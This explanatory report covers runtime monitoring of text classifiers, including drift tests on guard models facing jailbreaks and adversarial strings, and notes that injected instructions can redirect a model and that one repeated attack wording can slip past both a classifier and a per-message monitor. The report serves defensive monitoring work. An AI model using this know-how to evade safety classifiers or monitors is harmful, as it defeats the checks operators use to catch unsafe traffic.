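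For small text classifiers, the estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points on Amazon reviews and about 7 on online comments. Using average confidence as the estimate gave errors of 2.4 and 11 points, even after calibration on the old data. The method did worse on images of familiar classes that contained new subtypes, with average errors of about 7 to 18 points across four datasets.

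Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift. To see why, suppose a classifier labels a message "billing" if it contains the word "refund" and "returns" if it doesn't. Last year, half the messages were about billing and half were about returns. The word appeared in 80% of billing messages and 40% of returns messages, so it appeared in 60% of all messages, and the classifier was right 70% of the time.

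This month, 70% of messages contain "refund". If this is because more customers are writing about billing, accuracy has risen to 75%. If customers have started using the word more, but a message containing it is as likely to be about billing as before, accuracy has fallen to 69%. The messages and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so only labels or outside knowledge can show which has happened. The estimate also misses a change in the shop's labelling rules, because the messages and confidence scores stay the same.

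### The largest gap between two sets of scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is a common way to compare two sets of scores. For any score x, F(x) is the share of scores that are no higher than x. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any x:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x) \right|$$

Suppose the shop takes the classifier's confidence in ten messages from the reference period and ten recent ones:

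- Reference: 0.64, 0.72, 0.83, 0.86, 0.88, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99
- Recent: 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.66, 0.75, 0.81, 0.90, 0.94, 0.98

The table shows the gap at several scores.

| Score x | Reference scores up to x | Recent scores up to x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 0.72 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.3 |
| 0.81 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.88 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.2 |
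| 0.94 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.5, at a score of 0.81. This is weak evidence of drift because, with only ten scores in each set, chance alone produces a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. With 100 scores in each set, the probability of such a gap arising by chance would be less than one in a billion.

### How window length affects speed and false alarms

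A monitor can repeat this comparison after every message, using a window of the most recent scores. Right after a sudden change, the window still contains mostly old scores, so the gap grows gradually.

Suppose a window filled with new messages would produce a gap of 0.5, and the monitor raises an alarm at a gap of 0.2. The alarm then comes when new messages make up about two fifths of the window. The table shows the approximate delay and the chance of a false alarm in a single comparison when nothing has changed, with a reference set the same size as the window.

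| Window length | Messages until the alarm | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 27% |
| 100 | 40 | 4% |
| 200 | 80 | under 0.1% |

A short window reacts faster but is more affected by chance. With a window of 200, the shop could lower the alarm level to 0.14 and keep the chance of a false alarm at about 4%. The delay would then be 56 messages instead of 80, and the test could detect smaller changes.

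These probabilities are for one comparison. A monitor that makes a new comparison after every message has many more chances to raise a false alarm, so its alarm level has to be higher. Leong chose the level by running the monitor on 50 streams of prompts with no shift and recording the largest gap in each.

### Four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift

Leong tested this monitor on four classifiers that score how likely a prompt is to be unsafe. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are encoders with 86 million parameters each, fine-tuned on labelled prompts. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are LLMs with 8 and 9 billion parameters that their developers trained as guard models.

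Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. The new prompts were harmful requests paraphrased by GPT-4o, requests in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore), harmful requests inside long harmless texts, public jailbreaks, or harmful requests followed by a string of characters designed to fool DeBERTa. The scores of the first 100 or 200 prompts were the fixed reference. The 800 tests covered every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of new prompts, two window lengths and 20 random orderings.

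A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 tests, or 86.8%. In the other 106, it missed no shifts but raised an alarm before the change, on the stream without a shift, or both. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table gives the mean delay for each combination, with both window lengths pooled.

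| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Added strings | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

How the monitors rank by speed depends on the type of shift. DeBERTa's monitor was the fastest on paraphrases and the slowest on added strings. An operator who replaces a classifier should therefore test the monitor again.

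### What the alarms detected

The prompts before the change were all harmless, and most of those after it were harmful. The alarms therefore responded largely to a change in class frequencies, which the classifier may have handled well. A perfect classifier that scored every harmless prompt 0 and every harmful one 1 would produce the largest possible gap in scores and a very fast alarm. A classifier that gave harmful prompts the same low scores as harmless ones would produce almost no gap, and the monitor would miss a serious failure. Leong says the experiment measures how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

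Some of the prompts were also flawed. The test software cut every new prompt to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful part from 200 of the 300 long texts. GPT-4o refused to paraphrase some requests, and its refusals ended up in the test data. The jailbreaks came from public collections, and nobody checked whether they were newer than the classifiers' training data.

Real changes may also be slower or affect fewer prompts. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the KS monitor reliably detected only changes that affected at least 20% of prompts, and it needed about 365 prompts to do so. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a change affecting 4% of prompts after about 930 prompts.

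### False alarms on mixed traffic

In the main experiment, an average of 5.6% of the 500-prompt streams without a shift triggered an alarm, with a range of 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers. A service with 10,000 prompts a day receives as many prompts as 20 such streams, so at that average rate it would have roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one false alarm each day. The true rate could be higher, because the streams used to set the alarm level and those used to check it shared some prompts.

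Ordinary traffic is also more varied than a single research dataset. Leong combined 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general conversation, code and creative writing, and tested DeBERTa's monitor on them. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%.

Creative writing caused most of the problem. DeBERTa wrongly scored 62% of those prompts as unsafe, and the experiment left them out. A real service would receive such prompts, so its scores could vary even more. On mixed traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and barely changed in another.

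### An adjustment that failed without an error message

Leong also tested an automatic adjustment after an alarm. It uses conformal prediction to produce sets of labels meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. Before the shift, the sets contained it 88% to 91.5% of the time. On paraphrased prompts, that rate fell to 39.5% for DeBERTa, 36.5% for Text-Moderation, 19% for ShieldGemma and 17.5% for Llama Guard 3. The monitors for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 were also the slowest to raise an alarm on these prompts, as one would expect if those classifiers gave many of the prompts low scores.

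The adjustment gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new prompts. To measure resemblance, it trains a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones by their internal representations. With only a few hundred prompts and 768 to 4,096 numbers in each representation, the simple model separated old from new perfectly for every classifier except DeBERTa. The adjustment then treated all the old examples as equally unlike the new prompts and gave each one the minimum weight. Because the weights were equal, the adjustment had almost no effect, and the software reported no error.

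On the jailbreaks, reducing the representations to 32 numbers raised the share of sets containing the right label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong measured this improvement for only one kind of shift. The old labelled examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the results don't show how well the adjustment would work on a more ordinary change. An operator who uses this method should at least check whether the weights differ from one another.

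### Empty answers recorded as scores

An LLM used as a classifier can also stop producing scores. A reasoning model's intermediate steps count toward any token limit that operators set to control costs. Leong asked o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the safety of 100 prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, each model used all of them on reasoning and returned 100 empty answers. With a limit of 500, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores.

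In an earlier test, Leong's software recorded empty answers as a score of 1.0, which made several models appear to rate every prompt as unsafe. Software that recorded them as 0 would let every harmful prompt through. If the limit was too low from the start, a drift test might not detect the error, because the reference scores would contain the same default value.

The problem can also affect harmful prompts more than harmless ones. For half of its answers to be valid, o3 needed 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with an added attack string. The harmful prompts were also longer, so the cause is uncertain. Operators should count empty answers as failures and track how often they occur.

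### Changes made by the provider

Most of the recent field evidence of drift is about changes to the model rather than to the messages. A company that uses an LLM through a provider's programming interface (API) doesn't control the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a provider might make, including further training, storing the parameters at lower precision and editing the hidden instructions sent with each request.

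Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or about one per service every 14 months. Thirty-four of these affected models with published parameters, which users might expect to be stable. They found none in 19 OpenAI services.

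The researchers counted only very large jumps, but no provider confirmed a specific change. Two said they could not share details, and one of them added that it regularly makes changes. The method costs about $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices. It can't identify the cause of a change or show whether the change affected accuracy, and it works only with services that return probabilities.

Using a dated model version doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in start-ups whose fictional founders differed in name and university. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version in September 2025 and September 2026, making 5,400 requests each time. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the effect was about a fifth smaller in 2026. The study measured bias, not accuracy, and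 could not identify the cause of the change. Three of the four models Facchini tested in 2025 were no longer available through the same service a year later.

In a more extreme case that is harder to interpret, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o after a month. An effect that had been large in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, but a software fault could also be the cause, such as a default value replacing missing answers.

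A classifier's accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 7 of 12 maths tasks correctly before an update and 7 after it, but three right answers had become wrong and three wrong ones right. With only 12 tasks, this could be ordinary variation, which occurs even when a model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests from 2023 in which the same model version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

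The shop can separate changes in the model from changes in the messages it receives by sending the same few hundred saved messages to the classifier every week. If more answers change than usual, the cause must be the model or the software around it. If staff have labelled the saved messages, the shop can also see whether accuracy on them has fallen. To measure accuracy on current messages, staff have to label some of those. With a random sample of 200, they could measure an accuracy of around 90% to within about 4 percentage points.

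## What a monitor is worth as the classifier improves

As a classifier improves, a monitor has fewer errors to find but about as many correct answers to flag by mistake. In the example below, when the classifier's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the share of alarms that are right falls from 68% to 17%. At the lower error rate, the monitor is still worth running if an error costs more than about six times as much as a review.

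### The case against a dedicated monitor

A dedicated monitor is a separate component that an operator sets up to watch one classifier, such as an OOD detector or a drift test. The strongest case against having one rests on three premises:

1. A strong general model makes fewer errors than a specialised classifier when inputs change.
2. It reports its own uncertainty, so staff already know which answers to check.
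3. Alarms cost staff time and hold up decisions that were correct.

If all three hold, an operator should spend its money on a better model instead of a monitor.

General models make fewer errors on difficult unfamiliar data, but Gemini 2.0 Flash with instructions alone was still wrong 23% of the time on the hard inference datasets that Stacey and colleagues tested. Other failures have little to do with unfamiliar text. Injected instructions can redirect a model that is accurate on ordinary messages, and a shop's new labelling rule makes previously correct answers wrong even when the messages stay the same.

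The claim about uncertainty supports using a monitor that takes little compute rather than no monitor, because a confidence threshold is itself a runtime monitor. It is often the right one to start with, although it misses errors the classifier makes confidently. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) points out that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels fits, not whether any of them does. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can be confident that an aeroplane is a dog if the aeroplane has features that distinguish dogs from cats.

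They found the same weakness in text. They took a BART model trained on MNLI and set a threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI pairs. It also accepted more than 92% of pairs from QNLI, a different task, and more than 95% of pairs from SNLI. The SNLI result is less worrying because SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI and a model trained on MNLI can classify most of it correctly, so many of the accepted answers were probably right.

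### 100,000 messages at two error rates

The burden of alarms depends on how many the monitor raises for each error it catches. Suppose the online shop's monitor catches 40% of the classifier's errors and wrongly flags 1% of its correct answers. The table gives the results for 100,000 messages.

| | Classifier with 5% errors | Classifier with 0.5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5,000 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 2,000 | 200 |
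| False alarms | 950 | 995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 68% | 17% |
| Errors missed | 3,000 | 300 |
| Reviews per error caught | 1.5 | 6.0 |

If a person reviews every alarm and corrects every error among them, the monitor pays when the errors it catches would have cost more than the reviews:

$$\frac{C_{\text{error}}}{C_{\text{review}}} > 1 + \frac{f\,(1-e)}{r\,e}$$

C_error is the cost of an error that gets through, and C_review is the cost of checking one alarm, including the delay. e is the classifier's error rate, r is the share of errors the monitor catches, and f is the share of correct answers it flags. The right-hand side is the number of reviews per error caught, which is 1.475 for the weaker classifier and 5.975 for the better one.

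If a review costs $1 and a misdirected message costs $3, the monitor saves the shop $3,050 with the weaker classifier but costs it $595 with the better one. If a misdirected message costs $50, the monitor saves money with both, but the saving falls from $97,050 to $8,805 with the better classifier. These figures exclude the cost of setting up and running the monitor. If that cost were $10,000 per 100,000 messages, the monitor would save money only with the weaker classifier, and only when a misdirected message costs $50.

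The table also supports spending on a better classifier before spending on a monitor. The better classifier makes 500 errors without a monitor, while the weaker one still leaves 3,000 errors uncaught with a monitor.

The monitor is still useful even though a low share of its alarms are correct. If staff checked 1,195 of the better classifier's messages at random, they would find about 6 errors. By checking the 1,195 that the monitor flags, they find 200. The monitor is therefore 33 times as efficient as random checking with the better classifier, compared with 14 times with the weaker one.

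The calculation assumes that the monitor catches 40% of errors in both cases. A better classifier may mainly eliminate errors that were easy to detect, such as those on ambiguous messages, and leave the confident ones. If the monitor caught only 10% of the remaining errors, an error would have to cost about 21 times as much as a review. The shop therefore has to remeasure the catch rate whenever it changes the classifier.

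### When errors arrive together

The average error rate doesn't show when the errors happen. Suppose the 100,000 messages arrive over 100 days, 1,000 a day. The better classifier would still make 500 errors in total if it made one a day for 98 days and then, after the shop launched a new product range, 201 on each of the last two days.

On an ordinary day, the monitor raises about 10 alarms, nearly all of them false. On the first bad day it raises about 88, and 91% of them are correct. Staff can see from the jump that something has changed. If they then check every message on the second day, they catch all 201 of that day's errors instead of about 80. Over the whole period they catch 320 errors instead of 200.

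The calculation based on averages leaves out this benefit, which can justify a monitor that seems too expensive on a normal day. But a harmless change can cause a similar jump, as Swahili conversations did in the tests of guard models. Staff should therefore label a sample of the flagged messages before they stop relying on the classifier.

### When an attacker repeats one input

An average error rate is also a poor guide once an attacker has found a message that works. A better classifier may take longer to fool the first time, but every copy of that message then succeeds. If 2,000 of the 100,000 messages are copies of one wording that the better classifier gets wrong, the number of errors rises from 500 to about 2,490.

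A monitor that scores each message separately will usually flag all copies of the same message or none of them. If it catches 40% of the wordings that fool the classifier, an attacker needs to try fewer than two such wordings on average to find one that gets past both the classifier and the monitor, and the catch rate for an attack that repeats that wording is then zero.

Counting similar messages would reveal this attack even if each copy looked normal. Catching one copy is also far more useful than catching an ordinary error, because staff can then block the rest. If people have a reason to attack a classifier, its monitor should therefore compare messages with each other as well as check each one.

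### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The calculation counts only errors, but researchers often judge a monitor by whether it recognises unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong test. They say a monitor should reject an input when the classifier gets it wrong, and they call such inputs "out of model scope". The two aims conflict in two of the four possible cases:

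| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar message | Neither monitor should raise an alarm | Only an error monitor should |
| Unfamiliar message | Only an OOD detector should | Both should |

Even a perfect OOD detector would therefore flag the correctly routed complaint about a late sofa and accept a misrouted billing question.

Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliar data begins. When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. Any of these steps could mark the boundary, but if an image has a reliable label, it is clear whether the classifier got it right.

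The experiments tested how much this difference matters across 54 combinations of 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two neural networks. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median case. It did worse on altered images and adversarial examples, where it also rejected many correct answers. Among six real monitors, the best at OOD detection were not reliably the best at catching errors.

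The 93% figure depends on how many inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 100,000 messages fit no department, and the classifier gets them all wrong because it has no "none of these" option. If it also got 5% of the other messages wrong, a perfect detector of messages that fit no department would catch 17% of all errors. If it got only 0.5% of the others wrong, the detector would catch 67%. So the detector can catch a larger share of the errors as the classifier improves, but it adds less if the classifier can reject such messages itself.

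In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in an LLM. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on medical multiple-choice questions and scored new questions by their distance from the training data. A law question scored as more unusual than a medical one at least 99% of the time. But the same kind of score ranked a wrong answer above a right one only 51 to 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the model's own uncertainty raised this to 59% at best. Llama 2 7B is obsolete, but the result suggests that an LLM's monitor shouldn't be judged by how well it separates subjects.

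Developers usually define normal data for a detector using all the training examples, including the few that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues also found that removing those examples raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The shop could likewise leave misclassified messages out of its reference data.

### Replies to the argument

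Later work has partly adopted this position. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever the source of the input. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and ties the term to whether a model's predictions are reliable.

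One reply is that new kinds of input matter in their own right. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) note in *ImageNet-OOD* that systems that keep learning need to find new classes. If the shop receives dozens of job applications, for example, it may want to add a fifth department, which an error count alone would not suggest. But they agree that detectors designed for unfamiliar data are no better at finding errors than the classifier's highest label probability. They also found that newer detectors react more strongly to a change in an image's appearance than to a new kind of object. Zooming in on an ostrich, for example, substantially changed two detectors' scores but not the classifier's answer.

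Tamang and colleagues want developers to build models that handle changed inputs correctly and reject inputs from new classes. Li, Lu and colleagues show that these goals can conflict. Training an image classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar pictures helped it detect most new classes but cut its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by more than 10%. For the shop, that could mean catching more job applications while misrouting more complaints about sofas. A separate detector avoids this trade-off because it does not change the classifier.

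Unfamiliar inputs remain hard to detect even with better models. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on a large image model's internal signals to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using examples of both. The classifier still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and a real detector could not match it because it would not have the unfamiliar examples. A more complex classifier might do better with the same signals, so the result is not a strict limit.

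Another difficulty is that counting errors requires labels. An operator can choose the best monitor for known kinds of error but has no labelled examples of unforeseen failures. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar data in the tests while still scoring monitors by the errors they catch. Their argument is about how to judge a monitor, and an OOD detector can still be useful if it scores well on this measure.

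### A monitor that fails with the classifier

Guérin also co-authored a later study, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which treats the two kinds of monitor as complementary. The study tested monitors for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the planned limits. Another compared basic image properties, such as brightness, with the training data. A third examined the model's internal signals for signs of error.

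The model misclassified 20% of 2,212 test images. The table gives the percentage of its errors that each monitor caught and the percentage of its correct answers that each blocked.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23 | 20 |
| Image properties | 20 | 19 |
| Internal signals | 20 | 8 |
| All three | 48 | 39 |

On these images, the monitors for position and image properties were barely better than raising alarms at random, which supports the argument for judging monitors by errors. All three monitors combined caught about half of the errors, but with a drawback that the researchers consider too serious for safety-critical use.

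The results changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong 82% of the time. The monitor of the model's internal signals caught only 6% of those errors and blocked 46% of the correct answers, so the answers it blocked were more likely to be right than the ones it let through. They explain that such monitors depend on the model and are sensitive to whatever disturbs it. This one scored the runways that the model detected, so it probably had nothing to score when noise made the model miss the runway.

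The monitor of image properties did not depend on the model, and it caught every error on the noisy images, but only because it rejected nearly all of those images. Even with the lightest noise, when the model was still right 68% of the time, the monitor rejected 99.8% of images. It could therefore signal that conditions had changed but could not help decide which answers to trust.

A shared failure would also make a monitor less useful when errors arrive together. In the example with two bad days, if the shop's monitor caught 6% of the new errors instead of 40%, it would raise about 20 alarms on the first bad day instead of 88. Staff could easily overlook an increase from the normal 10 alarms to about 20. An operator should therefore measure the catch rate on shifted messages as well as ordinary ones.

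### Using a second LLM as the check

Dedicated monitors such as OOD detectors and drift tests use the shop's earlier messages. A second LLM that repeats the task usually has only the same message and instructions as the first, so it may make the same mistake.

Suppose both LLMs get 500 of the 100,000 messages wrong, and staff check every disagreement. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only 2 or 3 of the same messages, and staff would find nearly all of the first model's errors. If the models gave the same wrong answer on 400 messages, staff would find only 100 of them. In both cases, the first model is wrong in about half of the disagreements, so staff can't tell from that rate that 400 errors are getting through. The shop can measure the overlap only on messages that staff have labelled.

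The dedicated monitor from the earlier calculation might still catch 40% of those 400 shared errors, assuming they are no harder for it to detect than other errors. That would add 160 caught errors, each requiring roughly seven reviews.

How much two LLMs' errors overlap probably depends on what causes them. Random errors may differ between models, but a missing labelling rule or an injected instruction can mislead both. Giving the second model different information, such as labelled examples or the shop's current policy, should help more than asking both models the same question.

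*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes a stricter division of labour for autonomous systems. An LLM would help engineers translate written requirements into formal rules and predict what might happen next, but a program that checks those rules exactly would make the final decision. The program would ignore the LLM's suggestions if they proved unreliable. The paper presents no measurements. Its approach suits rules that a program can check without interpreting language, such as "never approve a refund above $500 automatically", but such rules can't determine whether a message is about billing.

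### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Some companies will have to monitor their systems regardless of this calculation. Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), applies to providers, broadly the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market. They must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that the system still complies with the Act. The effort must be proportionate to the risk, but the article does not exempt accurate systems.

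The online shop's message sorter would probably not count as high-risk. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, education and law enforcement among the high-risk areas. A classifier that screens job applicants is therefore much more likely to count as high-risk than one that forwards their emails.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

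The postponement covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in Chapter IX, but it depends on the postponed sections, which define high-risk systems and set the requirements that monitoring has to check. It should therefore start to matter in practice on the same two dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

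Article 72 does not explicitly require a system to check every input as it arrives, so it does not clearly require a runtime monitor. The Spanish regulator's guide, summarised in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, recommends automated alerts for sudden changes and regular accuracy tests. Alerts alone would not measure accuracy, and occasional tests alone could miss a failure between tests.
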